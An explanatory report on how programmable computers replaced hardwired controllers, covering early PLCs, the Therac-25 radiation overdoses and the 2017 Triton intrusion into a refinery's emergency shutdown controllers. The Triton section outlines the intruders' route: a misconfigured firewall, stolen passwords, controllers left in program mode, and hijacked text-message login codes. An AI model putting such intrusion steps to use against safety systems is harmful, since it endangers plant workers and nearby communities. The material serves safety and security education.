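# What Replacing Dedicated Controllers with General-Purpose Computers Did to Safety and Security

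## How fixed-function controllers gave way to networked computers

A control system reads the state of a machine or process and acts on it, for example by opening a valve, starting a motor, or cutting the power when something goes wrong. For most of the twentieth century, factories, refineries and power stations used fixed-function controllers, whose behaviour is set by their wiring or circuitry rather than by a loaded program. Around 1970, plant owners began replacing them in large numbers with general-purpose computers, whose behaviour can be changed by loading a different program. Makers of cars and medical devices did the same, and in time most of them connected the computers to networks. These changes made control cheaper and much easier to alter, but they also made it possible for a programming mistake, or a stranger with a network connection, to affect equipment that can hurt people.

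### A pump that cannot start

InstrumentationTools' *Programmable Logic Controller PLC Questions and Answers* includes a training exercise on protecting a pump from damage. The pump must not start unless a valve in its pipework is fully open, and there are further conditions for vibration and overheating.

The older way to build it uses relays. A relay is an electromagnet with a sprung metal arm. Current in the coil pulls the arm, which opens or closes a contact in another circuit. Two contacts in series make a logical AND and two in parallel make an OR, as Walker (2012) explains in *The Programmable Logic Controller*, a doctoral thesis on the history of programmable controllers. For the pump, an electrician mounts a switch on the valve so that it closes only when the valve is fully open, then wires the start button and that switch in series with the coil of the relay that powers the motor.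 When the valve is shut, the circuit has a gap, so the coil gets no current and pressing the button does nothing.

That is a hardwired interlock. An interlock in general is a mechanism that physically or logically prevents an action while a dangerous condition holds, and here the mechanism is a missing piece of circuit. To defeat it, somebody has to stand at the cabinet and bridge the switch with a wire. (It can also fail with nobody's help, if the switch sticks or the contacts weld together.)

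A pneumatic controller holds a quantity steady, such as the pressure downstream of the pump. That pressure pushes on a bellows inside the controller, which moves a small flap towards or away from an air nozzle. This changes the air pressure in a tube leading to a second valve, which opens or closes a little. The operator chooses the set value by turning a knob, and each controller looks after one such loop. *Control and the Digital Computer* (Bennett, 2002) describes the controllers on sale around 1950 as large and needing skilled mechanics to build and maintain them. GlobalSpec's *Measurement and Control Basics* says single-loop controllers still provide excellent control, but lists as their main faults that they are hard to reconfigure and cannot easily communicate with other computers in the plant.

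With a computer in the cabinet, the start button and the valve switch each connect to an input terminal, the motor relay connects to an output terminal, and one line of program turns on the output only when both inputs are on. At first the pump behaves as it did before. But that condition is now stored in memory, and anyone who can write to that memory can remove it, deliberately or by accident, without touching a wire.

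A careful engineer can also leave the old switch in the motor's circuit as an independent safety layer, meaning a protective device that still works when the main controller is wrong, broken or controlled by an attacker. This requires only a switch and some wire, but the switch looks redundant as long as the program is right.

### Relay panels and the first PLCs

The change began with a maintenance problem at General Motors. Its Hydra-matic Division in Ypsilanti, Michigan, built around two million transmissions a year on automated lines, one of them 420 feet long with 58 work stations, and each line had its own row of relay cabinets. *The Dawn of the Programmable Logic Controller (PLC)* (Ball, 2015) puts the cost of downtime on one line at $1,600 a minute in 1965 dollars. In 1968 the division wrote a specification for a "standard machine controller" that had to survive factory conditions,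 start with 32 inputs and 16 outputs, keep its program through a 12-hour power failure, and be easy to reprogram.

Three companies delivered prototypes in 1969. These were the first programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged industrial computers that read sensors and switch pumps, valves and motors. In May 1970 Bill Stone of Hydra-matic reported that relay panels had averaged 26 control failures a month for every 100 machine inputs, and he projected 8 for the new controller. Electrical maintenance fell from 26 hours a month to 13. Stone had backed the project from the start, and his figures came almost entirely from one machine that had run for less than a year, so the 8 is best read as a forecast by someone with a stake in the result. Still, a drop of that size is easy to believe, because everyone from the floor electricians to top management wanted to be rid of the relay panels.

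Hydra-matic chose the prototype that was easier to change. The computer maker DEC had stored its program in a memory made of woven wire. According to Walker, DEC's engineers wanted a memory that could not lose its contents, because losing the program might mean losing control of the plant. But any change required ordering a new memory board, which took about a week. The start-up Modicon let users plug in a programming unit and key in changes themselves, using ladder diagrams, the notation that plant electricians already used for relay circuits. Ball reports that Hydra-matic removed the DEC unit in 1971 and kept the Modicon for more than ten years. The Modicon's main attraction was its use of ladder diagrams.

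Cost also favored PLCs. Ball's earlier account, Control Engineering's *How Programmable Logic Controllers Emerged from Industry Needs*, gives $3,500 to $7,000 for an early PLC, against about $200,000 for a typical minicomputer installation. Computers had such a bad reputation among plant managers that PLC salesmen avoided the word. The word would have been accurate, because Modicon's first patent describes a general-purpose DEC minicomputer behind a simple panel, with a fixed master program that the plant engineer could not access.

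That patent, filed in 1969, already provides for remote access. Programs could be sent down an ordinary telephone line, so that a central office could diagnose faults and restore a lost program. The danger was limited because the programming unit was a separate box. One unit served many controllers, which saved money, and Walker points out that unplugging it also protected a running machine against accidents and sabotage. Many controllers still have a key switch for a related purpose, and the 2023 guide to securing industrial systems from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends leaving the key in the "Run" position except while someone is programming.

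### Refineries, minicomputers and Windows

Plants that make a continuous product had started earlier and moved more slowly. In 1959 Texaco put a computer in charge of a unit at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas. The computer took 103 measurements and had 14 outputs. Five of these drove valves directly, and the other nine only moved the set points of analogue controllers. *How To Plan Computer Control* (Phister, 1959) estimated that such a system cost $200,000 to $300,000, which ruled out all but a few processes. *We’ve Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), a memoir of mill work, describes the eerie sight of the controllers' knobs turning by themselves under an IBM 1800. Operators there often went back to running the process by hand, and the computer ended up as little more than a data logger.

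Engineers next removed the analogue controllers, which the Computer History Museum's *Computers in Control* calls "middlemen". In 1962 the British chemical company ICI let one computer run 98 control loops at a soda ash plant in Lancashire. Bennett gives two reasons why others followed: cost no longer rose in proportion to the number of loops, and a modification meant new code instead of new wiring. Falling prices also helped, with DEC selling its PDP-8 minicomputer for $18,000 in 1965. But engineers did not trust the computers, and many early schemes kept analogue controllers on the critical loops, which took over automatically if the computer failed to update its output in time. This arrangement was sound, although the instrument makers promoted it hard because it kept them in business.

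In the 1980s and 1990s both lines of development turned to personal computers. In *From Simplicity to Complexity*, Speake, who was a security architect at the control-system maker Yokogawa, describes a rapid move to Intel hardware and Microsoft operating systems, which customers wanted because it cut costs and matched the rest of their IT. *PCs assume more machine control*, a *Machine Design* article from about 1994, explains that the PC market was almost 100 times the size of the market for machine controls, so its volume drove hardware prices down, and that ready-made software for statistics, displays and scheduling was plentiful. General Motors was then converting two plants to PCs.

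In a 1993 survey, 71% of the 91 control professionals who replied expected industrial computers to be the core of all machine controls within ten years. The forecast was only half right. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) still held 47.5% of the world market for control systems in 2010, according to a market report that Walker cites. Windows mostly took over the layer above them, made up of the operator's screen, the database and the server that collects the readings. This was partly because Windows PCs were too slow for some control tasks. A task might need a new cycle every 20 milliseconds, but a Windows PC of the time could take 30 to 150.

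### Ethernet, remote access and modems

Many companies believed that their control systems were separate from the office network. When they checked after the computer worms of 2001, most found that the two were connected. Speake reports that they found ordinary file, database and web servers on the plant side, often without security updates or antivirus software, and with weak passwords or none.

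Control systems were connected to networks for practical reasons. Managers wanted production figures, and engineers and suppliers wanted to look at faults without driving to the site. NIST says the purposes were business connectivity and remote access, that better cost and performance encouraged the change, and that one result was "significantly less isolation." In *Legacy Industrial Control Systems*, a controls contractor's class on securing old equipment, Salkie (2017) suggests that an important unconnected system at a remote, unstaffed site may be better off with more connectivity, so that somebody notices when it goes wrong. Connecting it would serve safety but make the system harder to secure.

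In Salkie's account, the last stage came between 2010 and 2017, when Ethernet ports on controllers went from rare and expensive to standard. By 2017, modems for 3G and 4G phone networks were also common enough to belong on any inventory checklist. Each port or modem adds to the attack surface, meaning all the points where an outsider can send input to a system or change it. An isolated controller has little attack surface beyond the door of the room. The software behind the new ports had hardly changed. Modbus, a protocol that almost every PLC understands, typically lets any machine that can connect read and overwrite the controller's data memory, and some other protocols let it replace the program. These weaknesses last a long time because plants pay off control equipment over twenty or thirty years, whereas office PCs have a design life of about four.

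### Why testing changes

An interlock with ten on/off inputs has 1,024 (2^10) possible input combinations. A technician who tests one per second can check all of its logic in about seventeen minutes.

One kilobyte of memory holds 8,192 bits, so it has 2 to the power 8,192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. The usual estimate for the number of protons in the observable universe has about 81 digits, and just 34 bytes of memory have more possible states than that. General Motors asked for 1K of memory in 1968, so this is roughly the scale of the first machines.

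The comparison is a bit unfair because most of those states never occur. Part of the memory holds the program, which doesn't change while it runs, and the program's logic rules out nearly all the rest. Good design reduces the number much further. If the pump's program stores nothing from one moment to the next, 1,024 tests still cover it. If it stores one bit, such as whether the pump is already running, it needs 2,048. Adding a timer that counts from 0 to 999 raises the number to about two million, which a test rig running a thousand tests per second finishes in 34 minutes. With a second such timer, the rig needs more than three weeks.

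A panel of a hundred relays, each either on or off, has about 10 to the power 30 possible patterns, so nobody tested every state of these systems either. Computers made complexity easier to add. Walker notes that the size of the wiring cabinet limited how many alarms a relay system could have, because every extra piece of logic took up space. An extra line of program takes up almost none, so programs grow.

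Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2024) allows a reactor operator to rule out hidden design defects by testing, but only if the tests cover every possible combination of inputs, every sequence of them and every path through the logic. Only a very simple design can meet this standard. Unused inputs can be left out if the system can force them to a safe state, which reduces the number of combinations to test. The tested system must also match the installed one, so the easy reprogramming that helped sell PLCs can also invalidate the test results.

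Tests can cover only a sample of what a larger program might do. Electronic Design's *Testing Maps The Road To Confidence-From-Use* calls that sample tiny and warns that even the simplest change to the software can have unpredictable effects. This is partly why software safety standards mostly regulate the development process, as *The Use of Formal Methods* observes, even though the finished product is what everyone cares about.

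### Reliability, safety and security

Reliability is whether a system does what its makers built it to do, safety is whether it avoids harm, and security is whether it withstands an adversary. People often confuse them, and Speake remarks that many European languages have a single word for safety and security.

The pump example shows that a controller can have some of reliability, safety and security without the others. If the program omits the valve condition, the computer will start the pump against a shut valve every time, which is reliable but unsafe. If the wire to the valve switch breaks, the relay version won't start the pump at all, which is safe but unreliable. A program that includes the condition can be reliable and safe for years on an insecure controller that answers anyone who dials its modem, until somebody dials it. These goals can also conflict. Plants put off security updates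 that need a restart because restarting interrupts a process that has to keep running.

General Motors measured failures and repair hours, and the case for the computer on reliability was strong from the start. The company's figures did not cover safety or security.

### The same question about AI models

A narrow AI model is trained for one task. It takes a fixed kind of input, such as an X-ray image, and produces a fixed set of outputs, such as a score for one disease. A general model is trained on broad data and can do many tasks given instructions or light adaptation. Changing the instructions changes what it does, much as a new program changes what a computer does. Like a relay panel, a narrow model has a short list of possible outputs. A misleading image can make the score wrong, but it cannot make the model do a different task. Unlike a relay panel, though, a narrow model is impossible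 to test exhaustively, because even one greyscale image of 512 by 512 pixels contains about two million bits, which allows far too many possible inputs.

Developers have begun to replace narrow models with general ones in driving and medical imaging. General-purpose computers began replacing dedicated controllers half a century ago, and the results can be studied in a radiation therapy machine, a plant's emergency shutdown system, water utilities, cars, implanted and bedside medical devices, office computers and airliners. This report examines how that earlier change affected reliability, safety and security, and how much the effects depended on whether anyone had kept an independent safety layer.

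## Therac-25: a radiation machine that lost its hardware interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian state-owned company. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died from the effects. An earlier model, the Therac-20, shared some of its software and contained one of the same faults. But the Therac-20 had hardwired protection that AECL left out of the Therac-25, and the fault injured nobody on the older machine.

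Most of what outsiders know about the accidents comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist, and Clark Turner, a lawyer who was studying for a doctorate under her. They worked from court depositions, regulators' files and letters, and had to infer much of how AECL developed its software.

### Two beams and a turntable

A medical linear accelerator speeds up electrons, which can treat shallow tumors directly. For deeper tumors, the machine fires the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which then pass through a cone-shaped filter called the flattener. The flattener makes the beam uniform but absorbs most of it, so delivering a useful dose takes an electron current about 100 times larger than when the machine treats with electrons directly.

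The Therac-25 could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays, and a rotating turntable put the right equipment in the path of the beam. The electron position held magnets that spread the beam over a safe area. The X-ray position held the target and the flattener. A third position, field light, held only a mirror so that an ordinary lamp could show the operator where the beam would fall, and the beam was not supposed to come on in that position.

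If the machine produces the beam current meant for X-rays while the turntable is in the electron or field-light position, a concentrated, extremely strong beam goes straight into the patient. Makers of such machines traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to prevent this.

### From convenience to sole protection

AECL developed the Therac-6 and Therac-20 in the 1970s with a French company, CGR. Both were older CGR machines, the Neptune and the Sagittaire, with a DEC minicomputer added. Hospitals had already used the originals without a computer, and the new versions kept the standard interlocks. Leveson and Turner wrote that the computer "merely added convenience". On the Therac-20, separate circuits also monitored the spreading of the electron beam.

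AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start. The computer moved the turntable, checked its position, and turned the beam on and off. Some hardware protection remained, including a system that cut the power when a component failed, but AECL decided not to duplicate all the old interlocks. Leveson and Turner cite no document that explains why. They describe a wider tendency to think hardware backups weren't worth the expense, or to trust software more than hardware.

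One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program, and AECL also borrowed routines from the Therac-20. The software had very little documentation. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that it had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

### The six overdoses

AECL installed eleven machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. A normal single treatment is around 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. The overdoses hit small areas, so they are not directly comparable to the whole-body figure.

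| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose, in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 3, 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 26, 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but well below the 1987 dose | Skin ulcer, surgery, minor disability |
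| March 21, 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis, death after five months |
| April 11, 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's re-creation | Death after three weeks |
| January 17, 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Death in April; already had terminal cancer |

The display misled the operators. At Tyler in March 1986, the console showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had requested. The radiation was beyond what the beam detectors could register, so they gave a low reading. A sheet on the machine explained the code only as "dose input 2". *Medical Devices*, a later book appendix on the accidents, adds that AECL had expected only its own developers to see these messages.

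The machine also classed the event as a "treatment pause", which the operator could clear by pressing one key, P for proceed. Pauses were routine, and a therapist at another clinic counted about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. So the operator pressed P. She had no working video or sound from the treatment room that day, and the patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was getting up from the table when the second beam hit him. A medical physicist's account, *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), lists the machine's failure to shut down permanently as one cause of the two Tyler deaths.

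AECL repeatedly told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. After the Marietta accident, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers answered three days later that it could not. At Hamilton, the engineers could not reproduce the fault but suspected one of the switches that reported the turntable's position. They changed the switch system and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. But they admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they were not sure of the cause.

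When a patient at Yakima developed striped burns a few months later, the staff even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. The hospital's physicist later wrote that they had ruled out an overdose partly because of that claimed improvement. AECL sent them two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not be responsible, and wrote that there had apparently been no similar cases. After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm looked for one and found none. The clinic put the machine back into use on April 7, 1986, and it burned another patient four days later.

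### The edit that took less than eight seconds

Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, worked out how to trigger Malfunction 54 with the help of the operator, who remembered exactly which keys she had pressed. In both cases she had typed "x" for X-ray by habit when she meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor up to correct it, and pressed the return key quickly through the rest of the form. Hager had to practice typing fast enough before he could produce the malfunction at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

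The cause was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two activities finishes first. The program consisted of several tasks that shared the processor and communicated through the same memory locations. From Leveson and Turner's reconstruction, the sequence went like this:

1. The operator fills in the form with "x" and the cursor reaches the bottom line. The keyboard task marks data entry as complete and stores the chosen mode in a two-byte variable.
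2. The data-entry routine reads one byte of that variable, loads the beam settings for X-rays, and begins setting the magnets that bend the beam. This takes about eight seconds.
3. The operator goes back up, changes "x" to "e", and returns to the bottom line. The variable now holds electron mode, and a separate task reads its other byte and moves the turntable to the electron position.
4. The magnet routine should notice the edit and start again. But it looks for edits only while a certain flag is on, and a subroutine switches that flag off after the first of several magnets. It misses any later edit.
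5. The magnets finish. The data-entry routine finds data entry marked complete and moves on, with the X-ray settings still loaded.

The screen showed electron mode and the turntable was in the electron position, but the beam had its X-ray settings. No part of the program checked the beam settings against the mode or the turntable position. AECL's correction kept the flag on until all the magnets were ready and added a variable to show whether the cursor had left the bottom line.

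### The counter that rolled over

The accident at Yakima in January 1987 had a different cause. The operator moved the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment, then gave the "set" command, which should have returned it to the treatment position. The beam came on with the turntable still in the field-light position.

While the machine was being prepared, a setup routine ran several hundred times in a row, adding one to a variable called Class3 on each pass. If Class3 was not zero, another routine had to check the turntable's position before the beam could come on. But Class3 was a single byte, which can't hold a value above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed "set" at that moment, nothing in the software stopped the beam.

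The routine could have used any fixed number instead of a counter, and AECL repaired it by making that change. Lecture notes from NYU suggest that the programmer used a counter because the computer's add-one instruction took less memory than storing a fixed number.

If each press of the button were equally likely to fall on any pass, the fault would appear on average once in 256 presses. A tester who pressed it a hundred times would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong. The Tyler fault was just as hard to find by ordinary testing, because it depended on how fast an experienced typist worked. Ed Miller of the FDA argued in 1987 that, because factories and hospitals had run the machines for thousands of hours without an accident, designers had to assume that some timing errors would survive testing and had to prevent the worst results in another way.

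### The same fault on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same problem. Whenever a new class of students began using the machine, its fuses and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, then stopped for months. Borger found that the students edited the form in unusual ways and that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses. The cause was the same editing fault as in the Therac-25, but on the Therac-20 the circuits that monitored the spreading of the beam prevented it from turning on.

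The students triggered the fault often on the Therac-20, so luck or slow typing doesn't account for its safer record, and the difference in outcome is hard to explain by anything except the hardware. The comparison covers only the editing fault, and nobody reported the Class3 fault on the older machine. The protective circuits also hid the software error. The clinic had been replacing fuses ever since it acquired the machine without learning why they blew, and if it had investigated, it could have found the fault before anyone died.

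A good safety record on one machine does not show that software will be safe on another. Software that was harmless on the Therac-20 became lethal when AECL reused it in the Therac-25, which lacked the earlier machine's hardware interlocks.

### The safety analysis of 1983

AECL had examined the Therac-25 for hazards in March 1983, before any of the accidents. It used a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Its engineers assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining ones out of the analysis. They noted that software does not wear out, and attributed computer errors to faulty components or to random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. They gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10<sup>-11</sup> and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10<sup>-9</sup>, without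 justifying either number.

"Computer selects wrong mode" fairly describes what happened at Tyler, where the machine made that error twice in three weeks. If the figure is a rate per hour, and each of the eleven machines ran for 2,000 hours a year, the error should have occurred about once in 11,000 years across all of them.

According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to the 1993 article, AECL's later analysis used a generic software failure rate of 10<sup>-4</sup> per hour. This was far closer to the observed overdose rate. Six overdoses on eleven machines in about twenty months, again assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, is a little under 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> per hour. The two rates agree partly because AECL took its figure from the machine's own history. Leveson and Turner object to using one number for every kind of software error, comparing this to giving every possible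 failure of a car the same rate.

AECL's basic mistake in 1983 was to analyze the Therac-25 as though its software could not be wrong, after making that software responsible for most of the machine's protection. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that before every software-related accident she had investigated or read about, somebody had calculated a probability that helped persuade decision makers it could not happen.

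### Putting the hardware back

AECL first responded to the Tyler accidents with a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open, so that nobody could edit the form. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the hazard. AECL then began a series of correction plans, but the machines still lacked the changes nine months after the second Tyler accident. AECL's quality assurance manager said the changes would have prevented the 1987 death at Yakima.

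In February 1987 the American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment, and the advice stood until August. The FDA's director of radiological products wrote that even if the latest software correction worked, he was not convinced the software was free of other dangerous errors. The FDA required a hardware interlock on the turntable.

The final repair had two main hardware parts. The first was a single-pulse shutdown circuit, which stopped the beam after one pulse if it detected a dangerous level of radiation, whatever the software was doing. The old arrangement had required three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough to deliver most of a lethal dose. The second was a potentiometer, an electrical sensor that measured the turntable's angle independently of the old switches, with a hardware interlock for the turntable.

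An independent consultant had recommended the potentiometer to the Hamilton clinic in September 1985, and Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for an independent turntable interlock that November. AECL did not install one. Such an interlock would very probably have prevented the 1987 Yakima overdose, when the turntable was in the wrong place for any beam. It might not have prevented the Tyler deaths, because there the turntable was in a legitimate position and the beam settings were wrong. The Vancouver clinic had added an interlock that checked the current from the electron gun. AECL called it redundant, but it looks closer to what was needed at Tyler.

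A further analysis, finished in 1988, led to ten more hardware changes. An outside consultant inspected the code for the most dangerous functions. The consultant found no errors in the parts that spread the electron beam and selected its energy, but considered them too complex to trust, so AECL added interlocks independent of the computer. AECL added no further interlocks for beam shutoff, symmetry control or dose calibration because that code looked straightforward. Leveson and Turner doubt that any part of the program was straightforward.

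### Should software replace an interlock?

Leveson concludes in her 2017 article that the lesson has not been learned. She writes that in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons systems, software often replaces the standard hardware backups and often controls those that remain. She argues that engineers would not accept a design in which one hardware failure could cause a catastrophe, and that they should treat software the same way.

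Leveson and Turner had said nearly the same in 1993 about nearly the same industries. Neither article counts how many systems have lost their interlocks, so the claim about the trend rests on Leveson's long experience of accident investigations. That experience is some evidence, but it can't show whether the practice has become more or less common. In radiation therapy, at least, the written rules moved toward requiring independent safeguards. The 1998 international standard for accelerators requires a separate monitoring circuit on any machine that could exceed ten times its maximum specified dose rate. The circuit must limit the excess dose to less than 400 rads, about two ordinary treatments. The standard requires only that the circuit be independent, so a second computer might satisfy it.

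One serious argument for software interlocks is that hardware fails too. On February 27, 2001, a power cut interrupted treatment at a cancer center in Białystok, Poland, on an accelerator that was a Polish version of the French Neptune, the design behind the Therac-6. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's investigation report, *Accidental Overexposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Białystok*, a diode in the safety interlock had failed without anybody noticing. A fuse supplying the dose monitors then failed as well, and the machine drove its electron current to the maximum while the display showed a dose rate below normal. Staff had also set the limit on that current too high. Five patients suffered serious radiation injuries, and all needed surgery. Bone samples from three of them indicated doses of 6,000 to 8,000 rads.

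Accelerators with no known software fault also injured patients. In Rotterdam in 1988, a patient received 1,000 to 2,000 rads outside the treatment area from a CGR Sagittaire, the design on which the Therac-20 was based, according to *Rotterdam radiotherapy accident, 1988* (Johnston, 2008). The suspected cause was leakage. In Zaragoza, Spain, an accelerator irradiated patients at its highest energy between December 10 and 20, 1990, as *Accidental overirradiation syndrome* (1993) reports. The IAEA's training slides, *Major accidents in radiotherapy related to treatment units (b)*, add that after a technician's repair, an instrument on the control panel always showed 36 million electron volts, whatever energy the operator chose. The constant reading was a sign of the fault, but the instrument could not stop the beam.

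A program does not corrode or blow a fuse, and an extra check costs little once a computer is in place. The computer can also test the hardware. The 1998 standard requires a test of the overdose protection before or between treatments, and a computer can run it automatically every time. Such a test would have exposed the dead diode in Białystok. Leveson and Turner themselves accept that software can contain protection against its own errors. A program that compared the turntable's position with the beam settings would have prevented the Tyler overdoses.

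The weakness of that argument is that the protection was not independent of the rest of the program. The Class3 fault was in a software interlock that ran on the same processor, used the same shared memory and came from the same programmer. One error was enough to remove the protection, whereas the Białystok accident took two component failures, made worse by a bad setting. Putting the checks on a separate computer with separately written software, as some airliners do, removes much of this problem but also gives up most of the savings that made software attractive.

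The Białystok accident supports using software to test an interlock, while the Therac-25 accidents are strong evidence against using software as the only interlock. A machine can follow both lessons, because its computer can check the protective circuit before each treatment without being able to override it.

Leveson adds that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, where the program does what its designers asked but they asked for the wrong thing. The Therac-25, with its plain coding errors, is an exception. A hardware interlock can also have flawed requirements, since it blocks only the conditions that somebody thought to block. The single-pulse circuit is less vulnerable because it measures the radiation itself. Its designers had to decide how much radiation was too much, but they did not have to foresee the events that could cause an overdose, such as an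 operator typing quickly or a byte rolling over to zero.

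## Triton: malware in a plant's emergency shutdown system

Refineries and chemical plants have long had a second controller, separate from the one that runs the process, whose only function is to shut the process down. The Therac-25 had no such protection. By 2017 the second controller in these plants was usually a computer too. At a refinery in Saudi Arabia, intruders reached the shutdown controller from the office network and reprogrammed it.

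### What the shutdown system does

Engineers call the second controller, together with its sensors and valves, a safety instrumented system. Suppose a vessel normally runs at 20 bar and could burst above 40. The ordinary control system keeps the pressure near 20 by adjusting a valve. The safety instrumented system has its own pressure sensor and shutoff valve, and if the pressure reaches 30, it cuts the feed without waiting for an operator. E&E News, whose 2019 investigation gives the fullest public account of the Saudi attack, compares a safety instrumented system to a household circuit breaker.

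The shutoff valve usually needs power to stay open, so a cut wire or a dead controller closes it. This makes the system safe in most breakdowns, but it also means a trivial fault can stop a refinery for days. A good shutdown system therefore has to stop the plant in every real emergency and almost never at other times.

### From relays to three voting processors

Engineers first built shutdown logic from relays, which suited the job because a broken relay usually drops open, and an open contact stops the plant. They then used solid-state cards, each with a fixed function such as an AND or a time delay, and the wiring between cards determined the logic. The cards had no moving parts and no program, but a failed transistor can stick on as easily as off. If it sticks on, the valve it controls stays open, and the fault goes unnoticed until the valve needs to close.

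Programmable controllers offered plant owners the same benefits they had offered General Motors, plus event logs and self-testing. But they also had the transistor problem, and a processor could freeze with its outputs on. So in the 1980s manufacturers began selling PLCs built for safety, with duplicate parts and constant self-checks. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis of the Saudi attack by the industrial security firm Dragos, explains that safety controllers are generally PLCs made to a higher standard.

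The Tricon, made by the American company Triconex, now part of Schneider Electric, uses three processors. The NRC's *Review of Triconex Corporation Topical Reports 7286-545* (2001) describes how each sensor signal splits into three isolated paths, one for each processor. The processors compare what they received and settle differences by a two-out-of-three vote, so that all three start from the same data. Each then runs the same program, and a second vote decides the output.

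If one processor wrongly calls for a shutdown, or fails to call for one when it is needed, the other two outvote it. According to Dragos, the controller also takes a dissenting processor out of service.

By 2001 more than 2,000 systems had run for over 100 million hours without once failing to act when needed. But a shutdown system rarely has to act, so the number of real emergencies matters more than the hours. If each system faced one emergency a year, 100 million hours would include about 11,400 of them. Zero failures in that many emergencies is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 3,800. That is well below the 1 in 1,000 that the international standard allows at safety integrity level 3, the strictest level that process plants commonly use.

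The NRC did not treat this record as proof that the software was sound. Its staff wrote that no method could give a verifiable number for software reliability, a more cautious position than AECL had taken with the Therac-25.

### The key on the front panel

Like many ordinary PLCs, the Tricon has a key switch. When the switch is set to RUN, outside computers can read from the controller but not alter it. When it is set to PROGRAM, a connected PC with the maker's software can load a new program. After turning the switch back to RUN, staff normally remove the key and store it securely, according to the NRC.

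### The intrusion, May to August 2017

Petro Rabigh is a 3,000-acre refinery and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea, founded by Saudi Aramco and the Japanese company Sumitomo Chemical. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which assembles the public evidence, intruders had entered the plant's office network through a badly configured firewall by May 2017.

They stole administrators' passwords and used the company's remote-access service, mostly outside working hours. The refinery had a buffer zone between its office and plant networks, as good practice recommends, but it was also badly configured. Around May 29 the intruders reached an engineering workstation for the ordinary control system. They also used Windows' standard remote-control feature to reach the PC from which engineers programmed the safety controllers, and installed a back door on it.

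On June 2 the intruders loaded an early version of their program into one safety controller. Within minutes the controller detected a fault and shut the refinery down. Schneider's specialists tested the unit on site and then in their laboratory, and found nothing very unusual. The company attributed the event to a mechanical failure, and the refinery restarted after a week. Nobody did a thorough security investigation, and the intruders had two more months to test their work.

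The attackers' program, which investigators call Triton, Trisis or HatMan, ran on the Windows workstation under the name of a genuine Triconex tool for reading logs. It communicated with the controllers through the protocol engineers used to program them, which required no password. E&E News reports that it could overwrite only controllers whose key was turned to PROGRAM. At least six were in that position. The controllers raised an alarm about the key position, but the operators dismissed it because their procedures required them only to acknowledge such alarms once a day.

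Once installed, Triton stayed in a controller's memory and waited for commands. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), a technical report by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, found that an attacker could then read or change the controller's memory and run any code on it. A full reset would have erased these changes.

At 7:43 p.m. on August 4, the safety controllers shut the refinery down again. Idaho National Laboratory counts six controllers that tripped, while E&E News reports that two emergency shutdown systems acted and at least six controllers were infected. The engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. The shutdown had started because the redundant processors compared their copies of the program and found a mismatch.

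This time investigators looked more widely, noticed strange traffic between the office and plant networks, and found the files. The intruders deleted what they could. When the company began sending login codes by text message, the intruders changed the phone numbers on file to capture the codes. The refinery restarted on August 14. Later, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), a warning to industry, the intruders got into a file server to read how the plant had responded.

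Nobody was hurt. Disabling a shutdown system does no damage until something else goes wrong, but the intruders had also reached the ordinary control system and might have used it to push the process past its limits while the safety controllers failed to shut it down. Julian Gutmanis, who reportedly led Aramco's investigation, said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide or an explosion.

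Dragos considered deliberate damage much harder to cause than a simple shutdown, and so less likely, because the attacker would need to know the process in detail and get past the plant's other protections. E&E's sources believe the intruders did not intend the August shutdown and meant to keep their access until they had a use for it. How they would have used it can only be inferred.

### Three copies of one program

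Voting identifies a faulty processor by comparing its answers with those of the other two. This works for random faults, such as a flipped bit or a failing chip, because they rarely hit two processors in the same way at the same time. But the Tricon's design requires all three processors to run the same program. If somebody replaces that program on all three, they calculate the same wrong answer, and voting doesn't detect the error.

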